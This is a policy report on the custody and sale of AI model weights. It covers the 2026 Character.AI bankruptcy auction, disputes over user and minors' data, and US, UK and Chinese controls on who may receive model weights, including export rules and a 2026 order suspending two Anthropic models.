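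It could also be much faster. In a pre-pack, the parties negotiate the sale before the administration begins, and the administrator completes it on appointment or soon afterwards. The sale needs creditors' approval or an independent evaluator's report only if it happens in the first eight weeks and the buyer is connected with the company. Creditors often learn of a pre-pack only after completion, when the buyer of an AI company would already have the weights.

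## The Character.AI bankruptcy of 2026

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The platform lets people talk to AI characters, many modelled on fictional figures or celebrities, and its active users spend an average of two hours a day doing so, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company estimated its assets and debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, as IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal costs and the price of computing power and AI talent.

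Families had sued the company, alleging among other things that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children. Several US states had been investigating it since 2024, and authorities in Britain, Italy, Russia and Australia had also opened inquiries. This history largely explains why the states were so active in the bankruptcy and why most of their demands concerned the platform's users.

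### Disney hires the staff

Disney's first dealing with Character.AI was a cease-and-desist letter, sent in September 2025, over chatbots based on Disney characters. A year later Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its own chief technology officer, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026).

By late summer 2026 Character.AI's managers doubted that the company could survive if people kept leaving, and in September Disney hired most of the staff. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, citing Reuters, reports that 66 of the 86 employees moved and that Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years. This is consistent with Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026), which describes a commitment to hire at least 60 people at about $60 million a year.

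Disney and Character.AI signed a transition services agreement on 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing, according to a court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under the agreement, former Character.AI employees who now work for Disney help run the platform for a limited period and support the sale, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). Many of the people with day-to-day access to the models have therefore probably been Disney employees since September, although Disney is not buying the platform. The agreement presumably limits what they may copy, but press accounts do not describe any limits.

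Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, a ninth of what Disney expects to pay the staff. Dick (2026) sees the case as part of an emerging playbook for preserving AI capabilities, because the value of such companies can depend on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it. In effect, Disney made a licence-and-hire deal in which a judge has to approve the licence but not the hiring, since the company was not yet bankrupt at the time and its employees were free to resign.

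### From the filing to the bidding order

Character.AI's licence agreement with Disney is dated 13 October, the day after the bankruptcy filing. It made Disney the stalking horse, so any rival for those rights would have to beat its $20 million bid. The next day, Judge Brendan Shannon held the first hearing. By then 40 attorneys general had filed a notice of the issues they wanted any sale to address, partly because of "the speed at which bankruptcy cases progress" (quoted in National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #512*, 2026). Abigail Ryan, a lawyer for the states, told the judge that they would work with buyers on safeguards but did not want a new owner to repeat the same problems. The company's lawyer, Erin Fay, said that nobody had yet made an offer for the user data or the chatbot business. If no suitable offer came, the company planned to wind the platform down.

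On 28 October the US Trustee's Office, which supervises bankruptcy cases within the Justice Department, argued that the judge had to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman because the platform held identifiable information from users' chats (Geoghegan, 2026, *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale*). The court did appoint an ombudsman.

The US Trustee and the states also objected to the sale process. The states argued that it favoured Disney, whose hiring had already weakened other bidders' positions. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on 30 October that he would overrule the objections. He entered the bidding order on 4 November. But he did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, Realtid reported, and parties can contest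 those separately. Microsoft got a similar waiver from Inflection in 2024 without needing court approval.

The states' complaint about Disney has some force, because a rival bidder for the platform would be buying software that most of its engineers had left. By the company's account, those engineers were losing faith in it anyway, and Disney at least let them keep the service running. *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026) reports that the states raised the matter again in November, when they asked the judge to halt the licence sale, arguing that Disney had secured it before the case began. The transition agreement does include an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement", but it isn't clear from the title alone what was exclusive.

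The order let the company name a second stalking horse for everything that Disney did not want. On 5 November the company filed a 48-page template contract for such buyers, with the price and the list of assets left blank. Rijo reports that the buyer would take the assets "as is" and would have almost no right to complain after closing. Investigations by attorneys general would not count as a material adverse effect, the contract's standard for serious problems on the company's side. The template contained none of the nine conditions that the states had set in October for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data.

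As-is terms are common in bankruptcy sales because the seller will soon have no money to compensate the buyer for a broken promise. They suit weights badly, because the buyer would normally have no remedy if the file turned out to be incomplete or if a former contractor also had a copy.

### A bidder formed the day before

On Saturday 14 November, the deadline for naming its second stalking horse, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take over certain obligations and would receive a $350,000 break-up fee if another bidder bought the assets.

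Investors often form a new company to make a purchase, because this shields their other assets from the new company's debts. The practice has drawbacks for custody, since a new company has no security record to examine and may have little money to pay damages if the models or chats leak.

The contract named no parent company or investors, according to IBTimes UK. It also allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn. On 19 November Character.AI asked the judge to keep the backer's name confidential, arguing that naming it could reveal sensitive investment plans and make it harder for the buyer to compete in AI. The US Trustee and the ombudsman objected to a bidder with an unknown backer.

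A court filing then named the backer as Octave Fund I LLC. On 24 November the judge said he would approve Smirks and Pangs as a stalking horse (Russ, *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*, 2026). The US Trustee and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder but reserved the right to challenge other parts of the sale (Exame, *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats*, 2026).

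Six days later, the states were still questioning the ownership structure because of the provisions for undisclosed foreign investors, according to KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026). A fund's name identifies who manages the money, but not who the investors are or what influence they have.

The timetable also made Smirks and Pangs hard to examine. The company filed its contract with Smirks and Pangs on 16 November, and the general deadline for objections to the sale was 18 November, before the backer's name was public. Under the court notice, parties could object to the winning bidder after the auction only if it was not a stalking horse. This rule is ordinarily sensible because parties have had weeks to study the stalking horse, but in this case they had only days. The states' main objection to the platform sale is dated 20 November,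 so they had presumably obtained more time. They can still challenge how the company ran the auction and any changes to the stalking-horse agreement.

### The auction and the pending hearing

The company held the auction on 1 December and announced the results the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with non-cash consideration, according to CNA. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million.

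The company named Immersive Holdings LLC as the backup bidder for the platform. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs does not close, Immersive can buy the same assets, including the models. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, does not identify Immersive's owners. The stalking horse's backer was named in a court filing after the US Trustee and the ombudsman objected, and anyone who wanted the same information about Immersive would probably have to ask for it.

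The two sales come to $44.7 million in cash, less than 2% of the roughly $2.7 billion reported for Google's 2024 deal with the same company. The comparison is a little unfair because Google's price also bought the return of the founders, but it shows that a complete AI platform, with its models and millions of users, can become affordable to a fairly small fund. The cash price equals about three months of losses at the pre-bankruptcy rate. Losses should be smaller now that Disney pays most of the staff, but a buyer that could not reduce them further would soon be under pressure to cut spending, including on security, or to sell again.

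The court moved the sale hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. On 3 December the attorneys general and the watchdog reviewing the use of consumer data asked for another seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). Both sales are still pending and need the judge's approval to close. The company expects to close them on or about 31 December.

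### Which models are for sale

The contract of 16 November expressly lists weights among the assets. Exame, which examined the filed contract, reports that the list covers "AI models and their parameters" (another word for weights), along with the website, the apps, the platform software, training datasets and data the company has not yet processed. This is more explicit than most acquisition announcements, although Exame does not name the individual models.

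The model weights in the sale are probably a mixture of older ones that Character.AI trained from scratch and newer ones that it adapted from models anyone can download. The company trained its own language models until its founders left for Google in 2024. It then stopped developing them and came to rely on open-source models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. While he was still chief executive, Anand told Wired that the company had done a lot of work to move away from proprietary models, according to Futurism's *billion dollar ai company gives up on agi*. Neither article establishes whether the company still had the older files in 2026.

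For the adapted models, the choice of buyer makes little difference to public safety. Character.AI presumably made them better at playing characters and holding a user's attention. Someone who wanted a capable general-purpose model for hacking could download the original for free, and would probably prefer it. The older models date from 2024 at the latest and are well behind the 2026 frontier. No published objection claims that any of the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and no test has placed one at a danger threshold. The case is therefore useful mainly as a record of what a court asks when nobody has warned it about a model. A judge who had read a finding like OpenAI's about Astra might have asked much more.

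The adapted models may also come with restrictions. According to Baker Donelson, licences for open-weight models often limit how companies can use the models or how many users those companies can have, and a change of control through a sale may end the licence or force a renegotiation. In Delaware, a bankrupt company may need the licensor's consent even to keep such a licence. Smirks and Pangs could probably download the original model and accept the public licence in its own name. It could not do this if Character.AI had adapted a closed model under a private contract.

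### Disney's licence and the overlapping rights

Legal Reader reports that Disney's licence is worldwide, perpetual and non-exclusive, and covers parts of Character.AI's AI technology and its safety systems. According to Realtid, it does not cover the platform or user data such as chat histories. Disney would also acquire some of Character.AI's legal claims. A buyer sometimes acquires claims so that nobody can later use them against it or its staff, but the announcement does not identify the claims in this deal.

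These descriptions don't make clear whether Disney would receive weights. "Parts of its technology" could mean the code for training and serving models, the models themselves, or both. The mention of safety systems suggests that Disney would get at least some working software. This might include classifiers that check conversations, which are usually small models with their own weights. Disney may not need the main models, because it now employs people who know how to adapt open-weight ones.

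Because Disney's licence is perpetual, nobody will have an occasion to ask Disney to delete its copies unless it breaks the licence terms. By contrast, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, when somebody could at least ask what happens to Microsoft's copies.

Google may also have rights to the older models, because its 2024 licence covered the language-model technology that Character.AI had at the time. The licence would not cover most of what the company did later. The table shows the position if the judge approves both sales.

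| Party | Basis of its rights | Older models that Character.AI trained | Newer models adapted from open-weight ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | Purchase | Owner, subject to earlier licences | Owner of whatever Character.AI could own, subject to the original licences |
| Disney | Perpetual, non-exclusive licence | Unclear; depends on whether the licence includes models | Unclear, for the same reason |
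| Google | Non-exclusive licence from 2024 | Probably a right to use them; may have a copy | Probably none |
| Anyone else | Public licence to the original models | None | Can download the originals, without Character.AI's changes |

Smirks and Pangs could therefore own the older models without being able to stop Google from running them. It could also have to compete with a licensee that employs most of the people who built the platform. This would be lawful because the licences are non-exclusive. The bidders must have allowed for Disney's licence when they set their prices.

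The sale notice complicates Google's position because the company is asking to sell its assets free of other parties' interests "to the fullest extent" that section 363 allows. Bankruptcy law protects licensees, but the precedents leave enough doubt that a careful licensee would ask for the sale order to preserve its rights explicitly. Disney's problem is simpler, because its licence and the transfer of ownership should close at about the same time. The two orders have to be consistent, or the company could end up licensing models it had just sold.

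Character.AI's estate owns everything until the deal closes. Its servers and backups will presumably still contain copies afterwards, and Disney employs some of the former staff who still have access. The published accounts describe no duty to delete these copies, though the full contracts may well include one.

### The dispute over user data

The main objection to the platform sale is about users' conversations. The package covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included private chats about suicide, sex and mental health, linked to IP addresses, as well as the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They asked the judge to reject the terms, or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

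Character.AI's privacy policy helped both sides. The states pointed out that it promised not to sell personal information "for monetary consideration". According to *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026), it also allowed the company to pass information on in a business transfer such as an asset sale. In 23andMe's bankruptcy, the court relied on the formal policy in force on the filing date and gave no weight to the company's earlier website statements. It would help Character.AI if Judge Shannon took the same view.

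The states also complained that the agreement left the buyer free to do what it liked with the data after closing, including selling it, according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*. Exame's account of the contract is consistent with this. In one clause, Character.AI declares that users' consents allow the buyer to keep processing data for the same purposes as before. This is the seller's statement about what the law permits, and it doesn't commit the buyer to staying within those purposes.

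The company made some concessions when it announced the results. It said Smirks and Pangs would not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. It also denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, and said adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* said the exclusion of children's data appeared to address the states' concerns. The exclusion addresses the most urgent concern, but adults' chats about their health would still transfer, as would the chats of any child whom the company had recorded as an adult.

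The exclusion may not cover the models. In their October notice, the states accused the company of using chat content to train and improve its product. If that content included minors' chats, traces of them could remain in the weights, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training data. Deleting an account does not remove the influence of its chats from a model already trained on them. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which a company with about 20 remaining employees could hardly do before the end of December. The list of assets also includes training datasets. "Associated data" might cover examples taken from minors' chats, if those examples can still be identified.

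### Did anyone check the buyer's fitness to hold the models?

In October the states asked for an effective age-verification system, restrictions on minors' conversations with chatbots, safeguards for users in crisis and a way for people to delete their data, according to UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections*. They also wanted to stop a buyer from weakening existing safety measures, as CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reported. In a filing on 20 November they went further, arguing that the company could not transfer "the platform itself" without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. They relied in part on section 959(b), which requires a bankrupt company to manage its property in accordance with state law.

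These demands go beyond privacy, but they concern the service that the buyer offers to the public. A buyer could satisfy all of them and still keep the weights on a badly protected server or sell a copy to someone else. It could also shut the chatbot down and use the models privately, and most of the demands would then no longer apply. A law on companion chatbots covers companies that run them, so owning the weights would not be enough to bring a company under it. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that the states raised concerns about chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut that take effect on 1 January 2027. The sale is expected to close the day before, so those laws would bind the buyer almost from the start but might be of little help in stopping the sale.

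The US Trustee and the ombudsman were concerned with privacy and the bidder's identity. They dropped their objection to the bidder once they learned its name. None of the published accounts of the bidding order, the form contract or the objections describes a requirement that a buyer show how it would secure the models, who would run them or what it planned to use them for. The rules did allow parties to question whether some winning bidders could perform the contracts they took over, but this protects landlords and suppliers, and it did not apply to a stalking horse.

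The public information about Smirks and Pangs would not have answered such questions. According to IBTimes UK, the only person its contract required it to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although Character.AI told the court it had no ties to the bidder. A lawyer is a reasonable first hire for a business facing this many lawsuits, but the contract doesn't indicate who would patch the servers or maintain the safety filters after Disney's staff stopped helping. Octave may have a competent team ready, but nothing in the process required it to say so publicly.

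The states also claimed that Character.AI had told prospective bidders about safety failures that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or its users. Sellers have to describe their problems to buyers, normally under a confidentiality agreement, so the practice is not improper in itself. It would be a serious matter with a dangerous model, because a document explaining how the model's safeguards fail would be valuable to an attacker, and every bidder that signed the agreement could read it, including those that lost.

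Nobody was clearly negligent in leaving these questions out. The judge had to rule on the objections before him, which came from officials whose job is to protect consumers or the integrity of the bankruptcy system. The models were probably not dangerous enough to worry anyone else. But the same officials, with the same powers and a similar timetable, could well handle the sale of a more capable model, unless another law brought in an agency with a different job.

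### Builder.ai

Builder.ai's bankruptcy, the other prominent AI case of the period, is less informative. Builder.ai sold a service for building apps. Its parent company, Engineer.ai Corp., entered Chapter 7 in 2025, so a trustee took charge, whereas Character.AI's managers kept control of their company's sale. Baker Donelson concludes that the Builder.ai case, which was mostly about alleged fraud, did little to settle how courts will treat weights, datasets or AI licences.

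The allegations point to a difficulty for anyone buying a failed developer's models. The seller may have exaggerated what its AI can do, so a sensible bidder will want to test the model before paying. The seller can let bidders query the model on its own servers, which keeps the weights in one place. If it hands out copies instead, the losing bidders will have the weights before the court has approved a buyer.

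## Public controls on who may receive weights

Nobody with authority over dangerous technology took part in the Character.AI bankruptcy. Several public bodies can stop a transfer of model weights or attach conditions to it, but legislators gave them those powers for other purposes, such as protecting defence suppliers from foreign owners or preventing monopolies. Whether a control applies to a transfer depends mostly on who the buyer is, what legal form the deal takes and where the weights go, and seldom on how dangerous the model is.

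### CFIUS and foreign buyers

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets CFIUS review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, which an investor can have with far less than half the shares. A company incorporated in Delaware is a foreign person if foreigners control it. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) also lets CFIUS review some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review these investments if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in certain important decisions.

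A purchase of assets falls under CFIUS if the assets amount to a business. In one example in the regulations, an equipment maker stopped production a week before a foreign company bought nearly everything it had. CFIUS could review that deal because the staff, know-how and customer relationships also moved to the buyer. A foreign company that bought only a weights file from a bankrupt developer with no staff left could argue that it had not bought a business. CFIUS would probably disagree, since the file may account for most of an AI developer's value, but the example does not settle the question.

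A bare licence normally falls outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, because the licensee gets no control over the licensor. The FIRRMA bill introduced in 2017 would have extended that jurisdiction to cases where US companies supplied intellectual property and related support to foreign companies through arrangements such as joint ventures. After technology companies objected, Congress dropped the provision and left such transfers to export controls. If a foreign company took a licence and also hired the whole team, CFIUS could treat the combination as a business, as Britain's CMA did with Inflection.

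Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but some deals require one at least 30 days before closing. These deals involve either a buyer in which a foreign government holds a large stake or a US company whose critical technologies would need a licence for export to the buyer. "Critical technologies" largely means items on certain export control lists, so a change in export rules can also change who has to notify CFIUS. Since November 2026 no export control entry has covered model weights by name, so a private foreign buyer of an AI developer may have no duty to file unless the developer has some other listed technology.

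FIRRMA expressly extends CFIUS review to deals that arise from a bankruptcy or a default on debt, but the review can take longer than a bankruptcy sale allows. CFIUS responds to a short-form declaration within 30 days, but it may respond by requesting a full notice. A full notice can lead to a 45-day review, a 45-day investigation and 15 days for the president to decide, 105 days in total, and the parties usually spend some weeks on a draft first. Character.AI planned to close its sales 80 days after it filed for bankruptcy and 30 days after the auction. A foreign bidder on that timetable would have to approach CFIUS before it knew whether it had won, and creditors would discount its bid because of the delay. A CFIUS review and a bankruptcy sale can still run together, as they did when a Chinese group bought the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems.

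If the parties do not file, CFIUS can open a review years after closing, and the president can order the buyer to sell. A forced sale is less effective for weights than for a factory, because the buyer could keep a copy of the weights.

Foreign lenders get more lenient treatment, because a loan secured on a US company's assets does not by itself trigger a CFIUS review. CFIUS will consider the loan once a default makes it likely that the lender will take control, taking into account whether the lender has arranged for Americans to manage the business in the meantime. Review of a secured loan to a failing developer may therefore begin only when the lender is about to take over.

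### The export control on weights that never took effect

Export controls govern where a technology goes and who uses it, whoever owns it. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that placed model weights on the US control list for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Closed weights are those the developer has not published. The threshold for control was 10^26 computational operations in training. Under the new list entry, 4E091, sending such weights abroad would generally require a licence, with exceptions for some allied countries.

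This rule would have covered several ways that weights change hands. A foreign buyer that wanted the weights on its own servers would have needed a licence, and so would a foreign licensee or a foreign lender that took a copy on default. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) explained that a cloud company hosting a model could be aiding and abetting a violation, and should in some cases ask whether its customer intended to export the model.

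On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration objected mainly to the rule's limits on chip exports, which had angered both industry and allied governments, but it dropped the control on weights as well.

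The formal repeal took another 18 months. A BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deleted entry 4E091 and its companion provision, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the deletion. Until then, the control remained in the regulations, although officials had promised not to enforce it.

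### The order that took two frontier models offline

In June 2026 the same department used export law against two models from the developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer restrictions and went to selected customers.

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export powers against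 a particular frontier model.

The directive was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Officials call it an "is informed" letter because it is used to inform one company that it now needs a licence for something others may do freely. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and according to the version of its report in News Times (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

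The letter relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

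*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews, says that Lutnick cited that risk of diversion. He did not set out the evidence for it. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method for getting round Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration of the method and argued that the flaws found with it were minor and that other public models could find them too. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says CNN learned that the warning had come from Amazon.

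The department relaxed the order in stages. A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, because Lutnick had concluded that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic promised to work more closely with the government on security and that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

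The legal basis is open to doubt. Lutnick cited a provision about military intelligence in named countries, yet he restricted access for every foreign national. Four members of Congress from both parties asked him in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court little reason to rule on it.

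Most of the legal argument concerns access, not custody. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS had advised companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown reports that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

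The government's case would be stronger if a developer handed over the file. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, which export law covers. But the "deemed exports" rule treats showing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, and it leaves out object code. A foreign engineer's employer could argue that weights are closer to object code, since no human can read them. Entry 4E091 would have settled this by classing weights as technology, but its deletion reopens the question.

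The order showed that the government can act within hours when it believes a model is dangerous. But the shutdown happened partly because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and could not check their nationalities in an evening. A private owner with a dozen American engineers could comply with the same order by keeping foreigners away from the model, and could continue using it.

### What export law still covers

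Although 4E091 is gone, general US export rules still apply to unpublished weights. They restrict nearly all exports to a few embargoed countries, exports to companies and people on the government's restricted lists, and exports for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. Outside those cases, an American seller could probably send frontier weights to a buyer in most countries without a licence, unless Commerce had sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

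A letter of this kind binds the company that receives it. If that company later sold the weights, the buyer would not automatically inherit the licence requirement. Commerce would have to learn of the sale and send the buyer a new letter.

The November 2026 rule replaces the control on weights with tighter control of the hardware that runs them. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre provides a large amount of computing power to or for companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight explains that "for" covers a customer elsewhere that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. Exporters must also find out whether foreign data centres check who owns their customers. The rule could therefore expose a buyer of weights that secretly acts for a Chinese client and rents machines abroad.

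The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power that BIS uses for chips. An Nvidia H100 processor scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Serving a frontier model to the public takes many more than that, but a small team could use the model for hacking with far fewer. BIS's authority to make the rule is also disputed, because it had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

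A separate federal scheme for reviewing frontier models before release does little to control private sales of weights, because it concerns releases to the public. It is also voluntary. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the scheme exempted American companies' open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

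### Merger filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act imposes the US duty to report purchases above $133.9 million. Under the act, a non-exclusive licence does not count as an asset purchase, but an exclusive one can, because it gives the licensee rights that the owner can no longer use or sell to others.

Bankruptcy shortens the first waiting period to 15 days, so officials who had never heard of the buyer would have about two weeks to decide whether to ask for more information. If they ask, the parties must supply it and then wait another 10 days instead of the usual 30.

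Two filing exemptions matter for failing AI companies. A lender that takes collateral after a default on a genuine loan does not have to file, although whoever buys the collateral from the lender may have to. Deals below a size threshold are also exempt. Character.AI's two sales together brought in cash equal to a third of that threshold, so on price alone neither needed a filing. Insolvency lowers prices without changing what a model can do, so a distressed sale is more likely to go unreported than a sale of the same weights by a healthy company.

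Even a full review would cover only competition, not the security of the buyer's servers.

### Orders to delete a model

Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy algorithms along with the data behind them. It acts mainly under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' biometric data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

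The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 is the most useful precedent for insolvency, because the company was already in Chapter 11. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company for five years from using such systems for surveillance. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same. The bankruptcy court had to approve the settlement before it could take effect.

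Unlike most public controls, a deletion order deals directly with copies. Such orders commonly bind a company's successors, so an owner cannot escape one simply by selling the business. But the FTC can seek one only if the company broke the law in how it got or used its data, which rules out a dangerous model trained on lawful data. If the FTC has an order before a bankruptcy sale, the buyer knows about it when it buys. If the FTC starts a case only after closing, the buyer can argue that it bought the model free of claims about the seller's conduct, and the agency would have to show that the buyer itself was breaking the law.

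Excluding children's accounts from the sale may not affect any Character.AI models trained on children's chats. A deletion order could have covered those models, but it would have required proof that the training was unlawful, which would be harder to show if a privacy policy mentioned such use.

### The British power over assets and licences

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes closer than any US statute to covering the sale of a weights file. It applies to companies and to "qualifying assets", which include ideas, information and techniques with economic value. The act gives trade secrets, algorithms, source code and software as examples, so it would be hard to argue that weights fall outside the definition.

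A person gains control of an asset under the act by acquiring a right or interest that allows them to use it, to use it more than before, or to direct how others use it. A non-exclusive licence can therefore be enough. The buyer's nationality does not matter, so the government can review a sale from one British company to another. The act covers assets abroad if their holder uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there. It would probably cover weights on American servers if their holder used them to serve British customers.

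The first deal the government blocked under the act was the University of Manchester's agreement to license vision-sensing technology, which combines a camera sensor with a processor, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The business secretary prohibited it in July 2022 because the technology had both civilian and military uses and could help to build capabilities that threatened national security. No company was being sold, and the university would have kept its technology. A comparable licence from an American university would probably have escaped review under CFIUS's rules.

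The act's weakness is that reporting a transfer of assets is voluntary. Buyers must notify the government before they take certain stakes in companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and an unapproved deal of that kind is void. The original definition of the AI sector covered only some purposes, among them cybersecurity. The government can call in a deal within six months of learning about it and up to five years after it happened, but it may not learn about an asset transfer that nobody reports.

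Insolvency makes this harder. An administrator's powers over a failed company do not count as control under the act, so an outsider can take charge of the weights without a review. The later sale can qualify for review, but in a pre-pack the buyer may have the weights before the public knows that the company has failed. The government could then order the buyer to delete them but, as with a late CFIUS order, would have to rely on the buyer's honesty.

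### China and Meta's purchase of Manus

China's controls can apply to a company that has left the country. Manus, which developed an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year Meta announced that it would buy the company, for more than $2 billion according to press reports. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment.

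China's technology export regulations cover any transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including patent sales, licences of know-how and technical services. A catalogue lists the technologies that nobody may export and those that need an export licence. So although the sale was between a Singapore company and an American one, the ministry could ask whether Manus had needed permission when its technology and engineers moved to Singapore months earlier.

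According to press reports, another Chinese body, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase under the country's foreign investment rules in April 2026, almost four months after the announcement, and told the parties to withdraw.

The Manus case is a limited guide to the custody of frontier weights, because the company's agent relied largely on models from other companies, including Anthropic. China mainly wanted to keep the team and its engineering methods. The case shows how a state can treat know-how itself as an export, which few Western controls do. The drawback is that a founder who fears a government will claim the company's technology years later has good reason to leave early or to start the company somewhere else.

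### Do a developer's duties follow the model?

Three recent laws put safety duties on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. None requires approval for a sale of weights. They could still provide some protection if a new holder inherited the previous holder's duties.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. This duty does not restrict a sale by the company's board or trustee, because such a sale is authorised.

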